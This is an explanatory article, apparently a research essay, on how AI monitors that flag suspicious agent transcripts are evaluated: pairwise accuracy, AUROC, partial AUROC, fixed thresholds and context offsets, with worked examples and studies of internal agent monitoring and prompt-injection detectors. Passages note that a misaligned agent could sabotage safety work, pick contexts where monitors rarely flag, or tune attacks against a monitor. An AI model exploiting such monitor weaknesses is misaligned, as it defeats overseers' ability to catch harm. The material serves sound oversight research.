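# Pairwise Comparison and Standalone Scoring in AI Monitors

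## How does choosing between two items differ from flagging one?

An AI monitor is a model or classifier that reads an AI system's inputs, outputs, actions or internal activations and scores how suspicious they are. Companies run monitors over AI agents, which carry out tasks by calling tools, editing files and running commands, because agents now produce far more activity than people can read. A good monitor flags harmful activity and lets nearly all the rest pass. Much of the research on AI oversight instead measures whether a model can pick the better of two options. Researchers call the model under test a judge, a term for any model that evaluates outputs, whether it compares two or scores one.

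### One transcript or two

Suppose a company has a coding agent move a customer database to a new server, and runs the job twice. In one transcript, the agent copies the tables, checks the row counts and stops. In the other, it also writes the administrator password to a file that anyone on the network can open. A judge that receives both transcripts and has to name the unsafe one can succeed by spotting the extra command. The judge also knows from the question that exactly one transcript is unsafe, which it could not be sure of from reading either one.

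*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) describes a method for training agents to use tools safely, in which a judge reads two complete transcripts of the same task and selects the safer one. The paper argues that a single score obscures when things went wrong. For example, an agent that refuses immediately and an agent that aborts after opening a sensitive page reach similar outcomes, and scalar scores often rank them wrongly. To get a training signal, the method compares every pair within a group of attempts at the same task and adds up each attempt's wins, counting a tie as half a win. This total ranks an attempt only relative to the others in its group, so if every attempt was unsafe, the least unsafe one still earns the highest reward.

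A deployed monitor reads one transcript and has to flag it or let it pass. If it receives the transcript with the password, it has no clean version to show that the extra command was unnecessary, and some migrations do require moving credentials. It has to score how suspicious the transcript is, and someone has to set the threshold for flagging in advance. There is also no guarantee that anything is wrong, since the next thousand transcripts may all be harmless.

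A preference between two items doesn't show whether either is acceptable. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) addresses this by asking people to watch two clips of an agent, judge whether each is safe, and state a preference only if both are. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) makes the distinction more generally, describing "pointwise" models, which score one response at a time, as suited to uses that need a specific score for each candidate, and "pairwise" models as suited to uses where relative quality matters more than an absolute score.

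### The terms, on ten transcripts

The ten transcripts in the table are invented. Each has a standalone score, which the monitor gives to one item without comparing it with another. Scores run from 0 to 1, and a higher score means more suspicion.

| Transcript | Task | Truth | Score | Flag at 0.5? | Flag at 0.8? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Database migration | Harmful | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| B | Password rotation | Benign | 0.7 | Yes | No |
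| C | Database migration | Benign | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| D | Test repair | Harmful | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| E | Log clean-up | Benign | 0.4 | No | No |
| F | Software update | Benign | 0.3 | No | No |
| G | Test repair | Benign | 0.2 | No | No |
| H | Report formatting | Benign | 0.2 | No | No |
| I | Spelling fixes | Benign | 0.1 | No | No |
| J | Data plotting | Benign | 0.1 | No | No |

The monitor flags any item that scores at or above the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags A, B, C and D. The detection rate, or true-positive rate, is the share of harmful items that the monitor flags, here two of two, or 100%. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of benign items that it flags, here two of eight, or 25%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here two of four, or 50%. If the threshold rises to 0.8, the monitor flags only A. The detection rate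 then falls to 50%, the false-alarm rate falls to zero, and precision rises to 100%.

Prevalence is the share of items in the stream that are harmful. In the table it is 20%, far higher than anyone would expect among ordinary agent transcripts. The detection rate is calculated only from harmful items and the false-alarm rate only from harmless ones, so neither depends on prevalence, but precision falls as harm gets rarer. The audit budget is the share or number of items that reviewers can examine. Reviewers who have time for two transcripts and start with the highest score would read A and B and miss D.

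Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the judge ranks the two items correctly, with a tie counted as half. It depends on which pairs are included. A matched pair is a harmful and a benign item from the same context, such as A and C, the two database migrations. The table has one other matched pair, D and G. The monitor ranks both pairs correctly, so its matched-pair accuracy is 100%. A pooled pair is a harmful and a benign item drawn at random from the whole stream, usually from different contexts. Two harmful and eight benign items make sixteen pooled pairs. Transcript A scores higher than all eight benign transcripts. Transcript D scores higher than six, ties with C and scores lower than B. The monitor's pooled accuracy is therefore 14.5 out of 16, or about 91%.

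The same 91% turns up in a measure that seems at first to have nothing to do with pairs. Lower the threshold step by step from the top of the scale, and at each step plot the detection rate against the false-alarm rate. The area under the resulting curve is the AUROC. It equals pairwise accuracy on pooled pairs because each benign item moves the curve one step to the right, and the height of the curve at that step is the share of harmful items that score above the benign one (ties again counting half). Averaging those heights over all benign items gives the share of correctly ordered pairs. In symbols, for a score s, a random harmful item H and a random benign item B:

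AUROC = P(s(H) > s(B)) + ½ P(s(H) = s(B))

A perfect ordering has an AUROC of 1, and random scores have an AUROC of 0.5 on average.

A monitor is calibrated if its scores match how often items are harmful, so a fifth of the items it scores 0.2 are harmful. Ten transcripts are too few to test this properly, but the sum of the scores gives a rough check, because a calibrated monitor's scores add up, on average, to the number of harmful items. The scores in the table add up to 4.1, but only two transcripts are harmful, so this monitor's scores look too high if read as probabilities.

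### Order, threshold and probability

A monitor's scores may rank items correctly, separate harmful items from benign ones at some threshold, or be accurate probabilities. A monitor can do well on one of these and badly on another.

If every harmful item in the stream outscores every benign one, any threshold in the gap between them separates the two groups perfectly. Somebody still has to find that gap from past cases, and it may move when the agents or their tasks change. If the order holds only within matched pairs, there may be no such threshold. The monitor in the table ranks both matched pairs correctly, yet no threshold catches A and D without also flagging B and C. This is partly due to a context offset, a shift in score shared by all items from one context. Both migration transcripts score well above their counterparts from the test repair, so the benign migration ends up level with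 the harmful test repair. Comparing items within a pair cancels this shift, but applying a single threshold to the whole stream does not.

Probability asks for more again. Consider a monitor with only two scores:

- Every harmful transcript scores 0.02.
- Every benign transcript scores 0.01.

This monitor orders every pair correctly, and a threshold of 0.015 catches all the harm with no false alarms. But a score of 0.02, read as a probability, means that one such transcript in fifty is harmful, when all fifty are. That error is acceptable if a company only wants flags, but not if it wants to weigh the expected cost of a missed attack against the cost of a review, or to estimate how much harm the stream contains. Conversely, a monitor that gave each of the ten transcripts in the table a score of 0.2 would be calibrated on them but useless, because any threshold would flag all of them or none.

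### Tests that offer two options

Reward models are the most common subject of two-option tests. A reward model gives a response a number meant to reflect its quality, and developers usually train it on human preferences between two responses. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) observed in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that benchmarks for these models focus mostly on accuracy over pairs. They count a pair as correct when the model gives the better response the higher reward. The size of the difference doesn't matter, so a model that rates the better response slightly higher scores as well as one that rates it much higher. More recent benchmarks keep this measure, and some add stricter ones. *RMGAP* (2026) reports both pairwise accuracy and results from a test in which the preferred response has to beat three others. RewardBench 2 also compares one good response with several bad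 ones, as *Open Rubric System* (2026) explains, while JudgeBench and PPE compare two responses.

*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduced Plan-RewardBench, the benchmark closest to agent monitoring. Each example contains two transcripts of the same agent task with the same tools, and the evaluator has to pick the better one. One of the benchmark's four families covers safety. It pairs a good refusal with a worse transcript, such as one in which the agent complies with a harmful request or refuses only after making progress on it. Language-model judges scored between 41% and 84.8% on this family, with GPT-5 the highest. Six reward models that output a single number scored between 49% and 59%. The family has only 51 pairs, so random guessing would score between about 36% and 64% nineteen times in twenty, and none of the six reward models clearly beats it.

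The reward models scored each transcript alone, but the benchmark uses only which score was higher. The language-model judges saw both transcripts at once. Wang and colleagues suspect that strong models would be fragile when scoring a transcript without a second one for contrast. Their results on pairs make this plausible but don't test it.

In another kind of two-option test, two AI systems debate opposing answers, and a human or a weaker model decides which is right. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of 100 questions about little-known science and technology. Judges chose between a true and a false statement before and after the debate. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to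 79%, though that drop was not statistically significant. All the judges were guaranteed that one of the two statements was true. Debate can also be used to judge a single answer. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the judge sees one proposed answer and a critic's case, and has to label that answer.

When a judge chooses between two items, chance accuracy is 50% whatever the topic and however rare the harm, so a reader can easily tell whether the judge has learned anything. Labels are also easy to collect, because researchers can damage a good transcript in a known way and pair it with the original, as Wang and colleagues did for part of their data. Two people who independently picked the better transcript in the safety pairs agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.86. Agreement was high partly because the team discarded cases that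 stayed ambiguous after a second review, whereas a deployed monitor receives those cases too.

Choosing between two items also doesn't require a shared scale. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) evaluates AI systems that review scientific papers. One system made about 4 comments per paper and another about 19, so no fixed number of comments could mark a paper as weak for both. The researchers instead counted how often the weaker of two papers drew more comments, with ties counted as half, and the two systems scored 80% and 83%. This comparison doesn't measure whether the comments are correct or important. In a separate test, the system that scored 83% caught 71.6% of planted errors, and when users of its public version voted a comment down, the most common reasons were false positives and minor nitpicks.

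The same material can often serve both formats. *ATBench* (2026) builds safe and unsafe versions of agent transcripts in pairs, then requires a verdict of safe or unsafe on each complete transcript, which is much closer to a monitor's job than choosing between the two.

### A deployment that needs flags

Companies that use AI agents for their own research and engineering have started to review what those agents do. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a report from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes this practice. After the agents have acted, monitors read the transcripts and flag suspicious ones. People then judge whether the flagged activity is concerning and decide how to respond. The concern is that a misaligned agent, one pursuing goals its developers did not intend, could use its access to sabotage safety research or the training of later models.

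Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes how the company monitored its internal coding agents. A monitor built on Claude Opus 4.5 produced on the order of 10,000 flags a week. A second model removed common kinds of false positive, and a third step summarised what was left. A researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November the volume had grown to roughly 100,000 flagged transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, and that people read about 50 of those flagged.

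The monitor has to judge each transcript in this stream on its own, because none comes with a matching safe version. Its threshold determines whether it flags ten thousand transcripts a week or a million. Choosing fifty of 100,000 flagged transcripts means keeping one in two thousand, so a further selection has to follow the flagging. That selection requires comparing suspicious transcripts from different tasks, such as a database migration and a test repair, which matched pairs never require.

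## How much harm does a monitor with high pairwise accuracy catch at a low false-alarm rate?

Pooled pairs combine transcripts from different tasks, so accuracy on them is a closer measure of what flagging requires than accuracy on matched pairs. This accuracy is called AUROC, and researchers commonly report it for monitors. But companies can tolerate only a low false-alarm rate, and two monitors with the same AUROC can catch very different amounts of harm at that rate. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.95 could plausibly catch anywhere from about one in six to three in four harmful transcripts.

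### Why the area equals accuracy on pairs

The ten transcripts showed that AUROC equals pairwise accuracy on pooled pairs. When no two scores tie, the equality takes a compact form. Let h(c) be the density of harmful scores at c, and F(c) the share of benign scores below c, which is the chance that a harmful transcript scoring c outranks a random benign one. Then for a random benign score B and a random harmful score H:

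AUROC = ∫ F(c) h(c) dc = P(B < H)

This result comes from signal detection theory, the study of how people detect faint signals in noise. In a yes-no task, a listener hears one burst of noise and says whether it contains a tone. In a two-alternative forced choice, the listener hears two bursts, knowing that exactly one contains a tone, and picks one. The psychologists David Green and John Swets showed in their 1966 textbook that accuracy in the forced choice equals the area under the ROC curve from the yes-no task. Macmillan and Creelman (1996), in *Triangles in ROC space*, credit Green with the result in 1964 and stress that it requires no assumption about how the scores are distributed. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, proves it by cutting the area into thin horizontal strips, one for each possible threshold, and adding them up.

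As Micheyl and Dai state it in *A general area theorem for the same-different paradigm*, the theorem assumes an unbiased listener who gives each burst a number and picks the higher one. Landy notes that real listeners often favour one of the two positions. A language model that reads two transcripts side by side may depart further from the assumption, because it can compare them line by line instead of scoring each alone. If it does, its accuracy on pairs need not match the AUROC of its standalone scores. The two are exactly equal when researchers build the pairs from standalone scores.

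Even where the theorem holds, choosing between two items is easier than judging one alone. Suppose a listener's scores follow normal distributions with equal spreads, and the listener picks the burst with the tone from a pair 95% of the time. If the listener instead judged single bursts, half of which contained a tone, they would be right only 88% of the time, even with the best possible threshold.

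Hanley and McNeil (1982) applied the theorem to radiology in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*. In their example, one reader rated CT scans from 109 patients, 51 of them diseased, on a five-point scale from definitely normal to definitely abnormal. The ratings put 89.3% of the 2,958 pairs of diseased and healthy patients in the right order, counting ties as half. Flagging only the scans rated definitely abnormal would catch 33 of the 51 diseased patients (65%), with false alarms for 2 of the 58 healthy ones (3.4%). Also flagging the scans rated probably abnormal would raise detection to 86% and false alarms to 22%. With this reader's ratings, the only way to get the false-alarm rate down to 1% is to flag nobody.

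Ratings also require fewer cases than pairwise comparisons to measure pairwise accuracy. Hanley and McNeil calculated that a forced-choice experiment would need about 100 pairs, or 200 scans, to match the precision of these 109 ratings. The ratings give detection and false-alarm rates as well, which nobody can recover from a list of pairwise choices.

Pairwise accuracy over pooled pairs equals AUC, so papers may use either name. Nguyen and colleagues report the 83% for their best paper-review system as pairwise accuracy but call the same measure AUC in their appendix. A reader who sees only the word "pairwise" should check whether the pairs were matched or pooled.

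### Three monitors with an AUROC of 0.95

Suppose benign and harmful scores are both normally distributed, benign scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and harmful scores with mean m and standard deviation s. The scores can be any numbers, not just those between 0 and 1. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes this two-normal model as a typical assumption in the analysis of medical tests.

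The difference between a random harmful score and a random benign score is then also normal, with mean m and variance 1 + s². The monitor orders the pair correctly when the difference is above zero, so

AUROC = Φ(m / √(1 + s²))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Researchers on human memory use the same formula with different parameters, for example in *Forgetting in visual working memory*, where it lets them avoid assuming that the two spreads are equal.

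At a threshold t, the two rates are the parts of each distribution that lie above it:

- False-alarm rate = 1 − Φ(t)
- Detection rate = Φ((m − t) / s)

A false-alarm rate of 1% requires a threshold of 2.33, regardless of how the harmful scores are distributed. An AUROC of 0.95 requires m / √(1 + s²) to be 1.645, which many combinations of m and s satisfy. The table shows three of them.

| Spread of harmful scores (s) | Mean of harmful scores (m) | Detection at 0.1% false alarms | At 1% | At 5% | At 20% |
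|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.84 | 0.6% | 16.5% | 65.1% | 97.7% |
| 1 | 2.33 | 22.2% | 50.0% | 75.2% | 93.1% |
| 2 | 3.68 | 61.6% | 75.0% | 84.5% | 92.2% |

With s = 0.5, the average harmful transcript scores 1.84, below the 1% threshold of 2.33, and harmful scores are bunched so tightly that few reach it. With s = 2, the average is well above the threshold, and three-quarters of harmful transcripts go to a reviewer even though many score low.

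At a false-alarm rate of 20% the order reverses, and the monitor with s = 0.5 catches the most. Its curve starts below the others and later crosses them. Hanley and McNeil warned that two curves can enclose the same area and still cross. These three monitors have the same AUROC, so it gives no reason to prefer any of them, but someone who can accept only 1% false alarms should clearly choose s = 2.

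Even a 1% false-alarm rate is too high for the largest streams. Anthropic flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, which implies a weekly stream of 50 to 100 million. A 1% false-alarm rate would produce at least half a million false flags a week. The 0.1% column is closer to Anthropic's flag rate, and in that column the three detection rates differ by a factor of about a hundred.

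Harmful scores would spread widely, making s large, if some attacks were blatant and others well hidden. A strict threshold would still catch the blatant ones. Scores would bunch together, making s small, if every attacker kept to about the same mildly suspicious level, for instance because they had all practised against a similar monitor. Bunching also causes trouble for reviewers who start with the highest scores. With s = 0.5, scores above about 3.9 are more common among benign transcripts than among harmful ones, even if the stream contains equal numbers of each. Only about one benign transcript in 20,000 scores that high, but in a stream of 50 million that is more than 2,000 transcripts, and reviewers would see all of them before nearly every harmful one. Landy points out that, in general, flagging everything above a single threshold is no longer the best rule when harmful and benign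 scores have different spreads.

Real scores may not be normally distributed, and the normal model is least reliable far out in the tails, where a test set has few examples to check it against. I would not use the table to predict a monitor's detection rate.

 It does show that AUROC alone cannot supply that prediction.

### Measuring only the useful part of the curve

AUROC is the average detection rate across all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100%, weighted equally. Half of that weight falls on thresholds that would flag more than half of all benign transcripts, which no operator would choose. False-alarm rates below 1% contribute at most 0.01 to the AUROC. A monitor that caught no harm at false-alarm rates below 1% and all harm at rates of 1% or more would have an AUROC of 0.99.

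Partial AUROC is the area under only the part of the curve that an operator might use. For false-alarm rates from 0 to some limit α, with D(u) as the detection rate at a false-alarm rate of u:

Partial AUROC = ∫₀^α D(u) du

Dividing this by α gives the average detection rate over the range. For α = 1%, the average is about 7% for the monitor with s = 0.5 and 69% for the one with s = 2, although their full AUROCs are identical.

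Partial AUROC is still a kind of pairwise accuracy. Divided by α, it equals the chance that a random harmful item outscores a benign item drawn from the highest-scoring fraction α of benign items. So AUROC's weakness as a guide to flagging comes largely from the credit a monitor gets for ordering easy pairs correctly. Most of these pairs match a harmful transcript with a benign one that nobody would have mistaken for an attack.

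Mastrianni and colleagues use partial areas to study mammography, where an AI system might dismiss some scans before a radiologist sees them. The radiologist cannot raise a false alarm about a dismissed scan, so the combined curve covers only part of the range of false-alarm rates. In one dataset, the AI had a lower AUROC than the radiologists (0.789 against 0.847), but in the fitted models, letting it dismiss scans at one of its thresholds improved detection wherever the combined false-alarm rate was below roughly 15%. Someone comparing only the full areas would have had reason to leave the AI out.

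Partial AUROC has weaknesses too. Someone has to choose α, and a different choice can change which monitor looks better. The estimate also rests on few cases. In a test with 1,000 benign transcripts, a limit of 1% leaves only the ten highest-scoring ones to compare against. Finally, partial AUROC averages over a range of thresholds, but a deployed monitor has to use one.

### Activation monitors with thresholds fixed in advance

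Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested what happens when researchers have to commit to that one threshold. The study covers activation monitors, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations while it runs. They add little computation and can raise an alarm before the model acts. Gao examined four settings, each with its own prediction task:

- **Models Under Pressure:** whether an input describes a high-stakes situation.
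- **LASR:** whether the model Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request, predicted before it writes anything.
- **AgentDojo:** whether an agent running on Qwen2.5-7B will carry out an instruction that an attacker has planted in a tool's output.
- **ST-WebAgentBench:** whether an agent will fail at a task in SuiteCRM, a web application for managing customer records.

High-stakes inputs and refusals aren't harmful in themselves, so the "detection rate" in the first two settings is the share of these inputs or refusals that the monitor flags. Gao compared three monitors in each setting. One used only visible information, mainly text, one used activations, and one used both.

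Gao trained the monitors on one set of cases, set thresholds on a second and measured the results on a third. Gao used the negative cases in the second set, those without the behaviour in question, to choose thresholds that would keep the false-alarm rate within a limit of 5% or 10% with 95% confidence, and fixed these thresholds before the test. If there were too few negative cases to support that confidence, the monitor got no threshold and raised no alarms. Gao also decided beforehand that a useful monitor should detect at least 80% of positive cases at both limits.

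None of the monitors met that standard. The table shows the detection rate at each budget, with the actual false-alarm rate in brackets.

| Setting and monitor | AUROC | Detection at 5% budget | Detection at 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure, visible only | 0.940 | 38% (0.3%) | 67% (5.0%) |
| Models Under Pressure, joint | 0.957 | 64% (0.7%) | 74% (2.3%) |
| LASR, visible only | 0.899 | 61% (4.7%) | 74% (11.8%) |
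| LASR, joint | 0.935 | 72% (2.4%) | 78% (9.1%) |
| AgentDojo, visible only | 0.786 | 5% (2.7%) | 58% (20.0%) |
| AgentDojo, activations at the final token | 0.803 | 5% (0%) | 53% (18.7%) |
| AgentDojo, joint | 0.799 | 3% (0%) | 58% (20.0%) |
| AgentDojo, activations averaged over the request | 0.922 (single attempts) | 0% (0%) | 11% (0%) |
| ST-WebAgentBench, activations | 0.874 | No threshold | No threshold |

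In Models Under Pressure, adding activations raised AUROC by less than 0.02 but increased detection at the 5% false-alarm budget from 38% to 64%. On AUROC alone, the two monitors would have looked nearly equivalent. Some of the gain may come from where the thresholds happened to land, since the joint monitor also raised slightly more false alarms. But Gao's 95% interval for the gain runs from 15 to 43 percentage points, so the gain is unlikely to be noise.

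The joint monitor had a detection rate of only 64% despite an AUROC of 0.957, partly because its threshold was cautious. Its actual false-alarm rate was 0.7%, far below the 5% allowed. Under the normal model with equal spreads, a monitor with this AUROC would detect only about 48% at a false-alarm rate of 0.7%, and about 78% at 5%. The joint monitor therefore did rather well for its false-alarm rate.

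At the 5% budget, the AgentDojo monitor with an AUROC of 0.922 caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the planted instruction. This result needs the most care because the AUROC compares single attempts, while the detection rate counts cases, each made up of up to ten attempts at the same task. A case counted as caught if the monitor flagged at least one attempt in which the agent obeyed the attacker, and as a false alarm if it flagged any safe attempt. Keeping false alarms low over ten attempts requires a stricter threshold than over one. The AUROCs of the other AgentDojo monitors, which do compare whole cases, were only about 0.80.

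The detection rate is also uncertain, since catching none of 38 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%. When Gao reanalysed the data with one attempt per case, the monitor using visible information caught 5 of 14 positive cases at the 5% budget, and the joint monitor caught 2 of 14. These results are still poor, but they suggest that the near-total failure was partly due to the ten-attempt design.

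### Three ways for a threshold to fail

Gao traces the shortfalls to three causes, which call for different remedies.

ST-WebAgentBench had only 23 independent negative cases for calibrating the monitors, while Gao's method needs at least 29 for a 10% false-alarm limit and 59 for a 5% limit. The monitors therefore raised no alarms, so their false-alarm rate of zero isn't evidence that they worked. The same test still produced an AUROC of 0.874, because a study can have enough data to measure how well a monitor ranks cases but too little to set a threshold. With more negative cases, a threshold could be set, but it might still catch little harm.

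In LASR, the main problem was that too many positive cases scored no higher than the most suspicious-looking negative ones. The 372 negative calibration cases were enough to set thresholds at both budgets. Gao also tried the activation monitor without the safety margin that the 95% confidence requirement adds. At the 5% budget it still detected only 75% of positive cases, so the margin was not the main obstacle. At the 10% budget it detected 81%, but false alarms rose to 11.4%, over the budget. The LASR test set also shared 207 of its 969 requests with the training data. On the 762 new requests, the joint monitor had an AUROC of 0.943 and detected 71% at the 5% budget, so the shared requests don't explain the result. Improving detection here would require a monitor that separates the difficult cases better.

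In AgentDojo, the user tasks differed between calibration and test, while the agent, code and benchmark stayed the same. The activation monitor's threshold for the 10% budget should have kept false alarms below about 9% with 95% confidence, but the monitor raised them in 14 of 75 negative cases (18.7%). If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, 14 or more false alarms would have occurred in fewer than 1 in 500 tests. The joint monitor and the monitor using only visible information each raised 15 false alarms (20%). Since the latter doesn't use activations, the problem is not limited to activation monitors. A company whose agents take on new kinds of work every month should expect larger changes in distribution.

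The alarms were also concentrated in one part of the benchmark. At the 5% budget, all correct detections by the three main AgentDojo monitors came from tasks in the messaging application Slack. Both false alarms from the monitor using visible information also came from Slack tasks, so its false-alarm rate was 14% on Slack and 2.7% overall. A context offset could produce this pattern, though Gao did not test for one.

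The evidence doesn't show that activation monitors fail in general, and Gao doesn't claim that it does. Activations clearly improved detection in Models Under Pressure and LASR. Gao fixed the designs of the AgentDojo and ST-WebAgentBench tests before collecting the test data, but both tests used one layer of a single 7-billion-parameter model. The AgentDojo test also covered only one type of attack and had fewer than the 40 positive cases Gao had planned for. For the other two settings, Gao had already seen earlier results on the benchmarks. The study is better evidence that a monitor with a high AUROC can flag poorly than of how often this happens.

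Because AUROC gives so little weight to low false-alarm rates, monitors could be trained on partial AUROC instead. Gao tried this on LASR with a false-alarm limit of 10%. Full AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at the 10% limit rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and false alarms fell from 8.7% to 6.7%, so the monitor with the lower AUROC was the better one at that limit. Gao had already inspected the test results by then, however, so the improvement may partly reflect hindsight. In a separate version for a 5% limit, whose design Gao fixed in advance, detection fell from 71.9% to 57.4%. This may be because a narrower range leaves fewer negative examples to learn from, but the study doesn't establish this.

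## Can a judge order every matched pair correctly and still have no usable threshold?

Yes, and four items are enough to show it. Suppose a judge scores one benign and one harmful item from each of two contexts.

| Context | Benign item | Harmful item |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 |
| B | 6 | 7 |

The harmful item scores higher than the benign one in both contexts, so matched-pair accuracy is 100%. Pooling the contexts gives four harmful-benign pairs, and the judge orders three of them correctly. It scores the harmful item from A (3) below the benign item from B (6), so pooled accuracy is 75%. The threshold has to be 3 or lower to catch both harmful items, but it then also flags the benign item from B. A threshold of 7 avoids false alarms but misses the harmful item from A.

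Context A might be tasks that format reports, and context B might be tasks that handle passwords. Harm adds one point to the score, while moving from A to B adds four. A score of 6 on its own could therefore come from a harmless item in B or a very suspicious one in A.

### How large the offsets have to be

The example generalises to a simple model:

score = context offset + harm signal + noise

The harm signal is d for a harmful item and zero for a benign one. Offsets are normally distributed across contexts with standard deviation τ, and noise is normally distributed across items with standard deviation σ. For now, we assume harm is equally common in every context.

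In a matched pair the offset cancels, leaving a difference in scores with mean d and variance 2σ², so

Matched-pair accuracy = Φ(d / √(2σ²))

In a pooled pair the offsets usually differ, which adds 2τ² to the variance:

AUROC = Φ(d / √(2(σ² + τ²)))

Across the whole stream, benign scores have a standard deviation of √(σ² + τ²). A 1% false-alarm rate puts the threshold 2.33 of these standard deviations above the benign average, which gives

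Detection rate at 1% false alarms = Φ(d / √(σ² + τ²) − 2.33)

With a harm signal of 3, noise of 1 and offsets of 3, matched-pair accuracy is Φ(3/√2), or about 98%. AUROC is Φ(3/√20), or about 75%. The detection rate at 1% false alarms is Φ(3/√10 − 2.33), or about 8%. The table varies only the offsets.

| Spread of offsets (τ) | Matched-pair accuracy | AUROC | Detection at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
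| 0 | 98% | 98% | 75% |
| 1 | 98% | 93% | 42% |
| 2 | 98% | 83% | 16% |
| 3 | 98% | 75% | 8% |
| 10 | 98% | 58% | 2% |

A benchmark of matched pairs would give all five monitors the same result. Even when the offsets vary only as much as the noise does, detection falls from 75% to 42%, though AUROC is still a respectable 93%.

The 8% is also very unevenly distributed across contexts. With τ = 3, the threshold is 7.36 points above the benign average. In a context with an average offset, the monitor flags fewer than one harmful item in 100,000. About one context in 44 has an offset of 6 or more. At an offset of 6, the monitor catches 95% of the harm and raises false alarms on 9% of benign items. A single threshold here mostly identifies contexts with high offsets, while most of the harm lies in contexts where the monitor almost never raises a flag.

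If the operator knew every context's offset, a threshold 2.33 points above each context's own benign average would catch 75% of the harm, again with 1% false alarms. Even one earlier item from the same context, known to be benign, would help a lot. Subtracting its score from each new score removes the offset, as comparing the two items in a matched pair does, but it also doubles the variance of the noise, so detection is 42%. This method can't be used in a context with no history.

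### The same problem in medical tests

Medical statisticians worked through this problem well before AI monitors existed. In their work, the contexts are covariates, such as a patient's age or the clinic that ran the test. *Accommodating covariates in receiver operating characteristic analysis* (Janes, Longton and Pepe, 2009) describes a covariate-adjusted ROC curve, which compares each ill patient only with healthy patients who have the same covariate value. The area under this curve is matched-pair accuracy, the chance that an ill patient scores higher than a healthy one with the same covariate value.

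Janes and colleagues don't consider this area clinically relevant, because a doctor's task is not to work out which of two patients is ill. They prefer the height of the adjusted curve at a chosen false-alarm rate, which is the detection rate when each group has its own threshold, set to give that false-alarm rate. In the model above, this detection rate is 75%, compared with 8% on the ordinary pooled curve.

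With a common threshold, false-alarm rates differ between groups. *Adjusting for Covariate Effects on Classification Accuracy Using the Covariate-Adjusted ROC Curve* (Janes and Pepe, 2006) gives the example of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein that doctors measure in blood to screen for prostate cancer. PSA tends to rise with age, so one threshold for all men produces far more false alarms among older men than younger men. The paper also gives an example from radiology that is close to the case of AI judges. When researchers pool the ratings of several readers who use the rating scale differently, the combined ROC curve falls below each reader's own curve.

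Pooling can also make a test look better when harm is more common in the contexts with high offsets, a case the model has so far excluded. Janes and colleagues simulated a test that was equally accurate at two clinics but gave higher scores at one of them. When half the patients at each clinic were ill, the pooled curve lay below the clinics' own curve. When 36% were ill at the low-scoring clinic and 83% at the high-scoring one, the pooled curve lay above the clinics' curve. PSA has the same problem because older men have both higher PSA and more cancer, so part of the pooled accuracy is due to age.

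In an extreme case, a monitor can get every matched pair wrong and still have a useful threshold:

- Context A has nine benign items that score 3 and one harmful item that scores 2.
- Context B has one benign item that scores 8 and nine harmful items that score 7.

Matched-pair accuracy is zero, but the monitor orders 81 of the 100 pooled pairs correctly. A threshold of 7 catches nine of the ten harmful items and flags one of the ten benign ones. So matched-pair accuracy is neither sufficient nor necessary for accurate flagging.

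Whether accuracy that comes from context should count depends on the purpose. Janes and Pepe want to know how well PSA works among men of the same age, so they call the pooled curve overly optimistic. A company that flags transcripts would benefit from any real link between context and harm, but a misaligned agent may be able to choose the contexts in which it acts. In the model with τ = 3, suppose harmful items come from contexts whose offsets are on average 3 points higher than those of benign items. AUROC rises from 75% to 91%, and detection at 1% false alarms rises from 8% to 33%. If the offsets are instead 3 points lower on average, AUROC falls to 50%, which is no better than chance. Matched-pair accuracy is 98% in both cases.

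An AUROC calculated from the pooled scores of a matched benchmark may differ from the monitor's AUROC in deployment, because the pairing makes harm equally common in every context, which may not be true of the real stream. Medical researchers face the same problem in matched case-control studies, which pair ill people with healthy people of the same age, for example. Janes and Pepe, in *Matching in studies of classification accuracy*, found that analyses of such studies have to adjust for the matching, because unadjusted accuracy can be biased.

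Brentnall, Cuzick and colleagues (2014), in *A concordance index for matched case-control studies with applications in cancer risk*, evaluated a lung cancer risk score based on smoking and four other factors. In one dataset, which matched 579 people with lung cancer to people without it by age and gender, the score had an accuracy of 0.80 within matched groups but only about 0.7 when the researchers ignored the matching. Its AUROC was closer to 0.8 in two other datasets that were not matched by age, probably because age correlates with both the risk score and the disease. The pooled figure from the matched data therefore measured neither accuracy within groups nor performance in an ordinary population.

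In their breast cancer data, the difference was smaller but mattered more in practice. Dense breast tissue raises the risk of cancer, but younger women have denser tissue on average. Density ordered 60% of pairs correctly within age groups (95% interval 53% to 67%) and 54% when ages were pooled (48% to 61%). The pooled interval includes 50%, so someone relying on it could not have ruled out that density was no better than chance.

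### One threshold for 23 languages

*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) directly measured context offsets in AI evaluators, with language as the context. Eight evaluators scored the same responses from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, in the original language and in professional translations into 22 others. Four evaluators were language models that rated each response from 1 to 5, and four were reward models. High scores mean good responses here, so a filter would accept everything above the threshold and block the rest.

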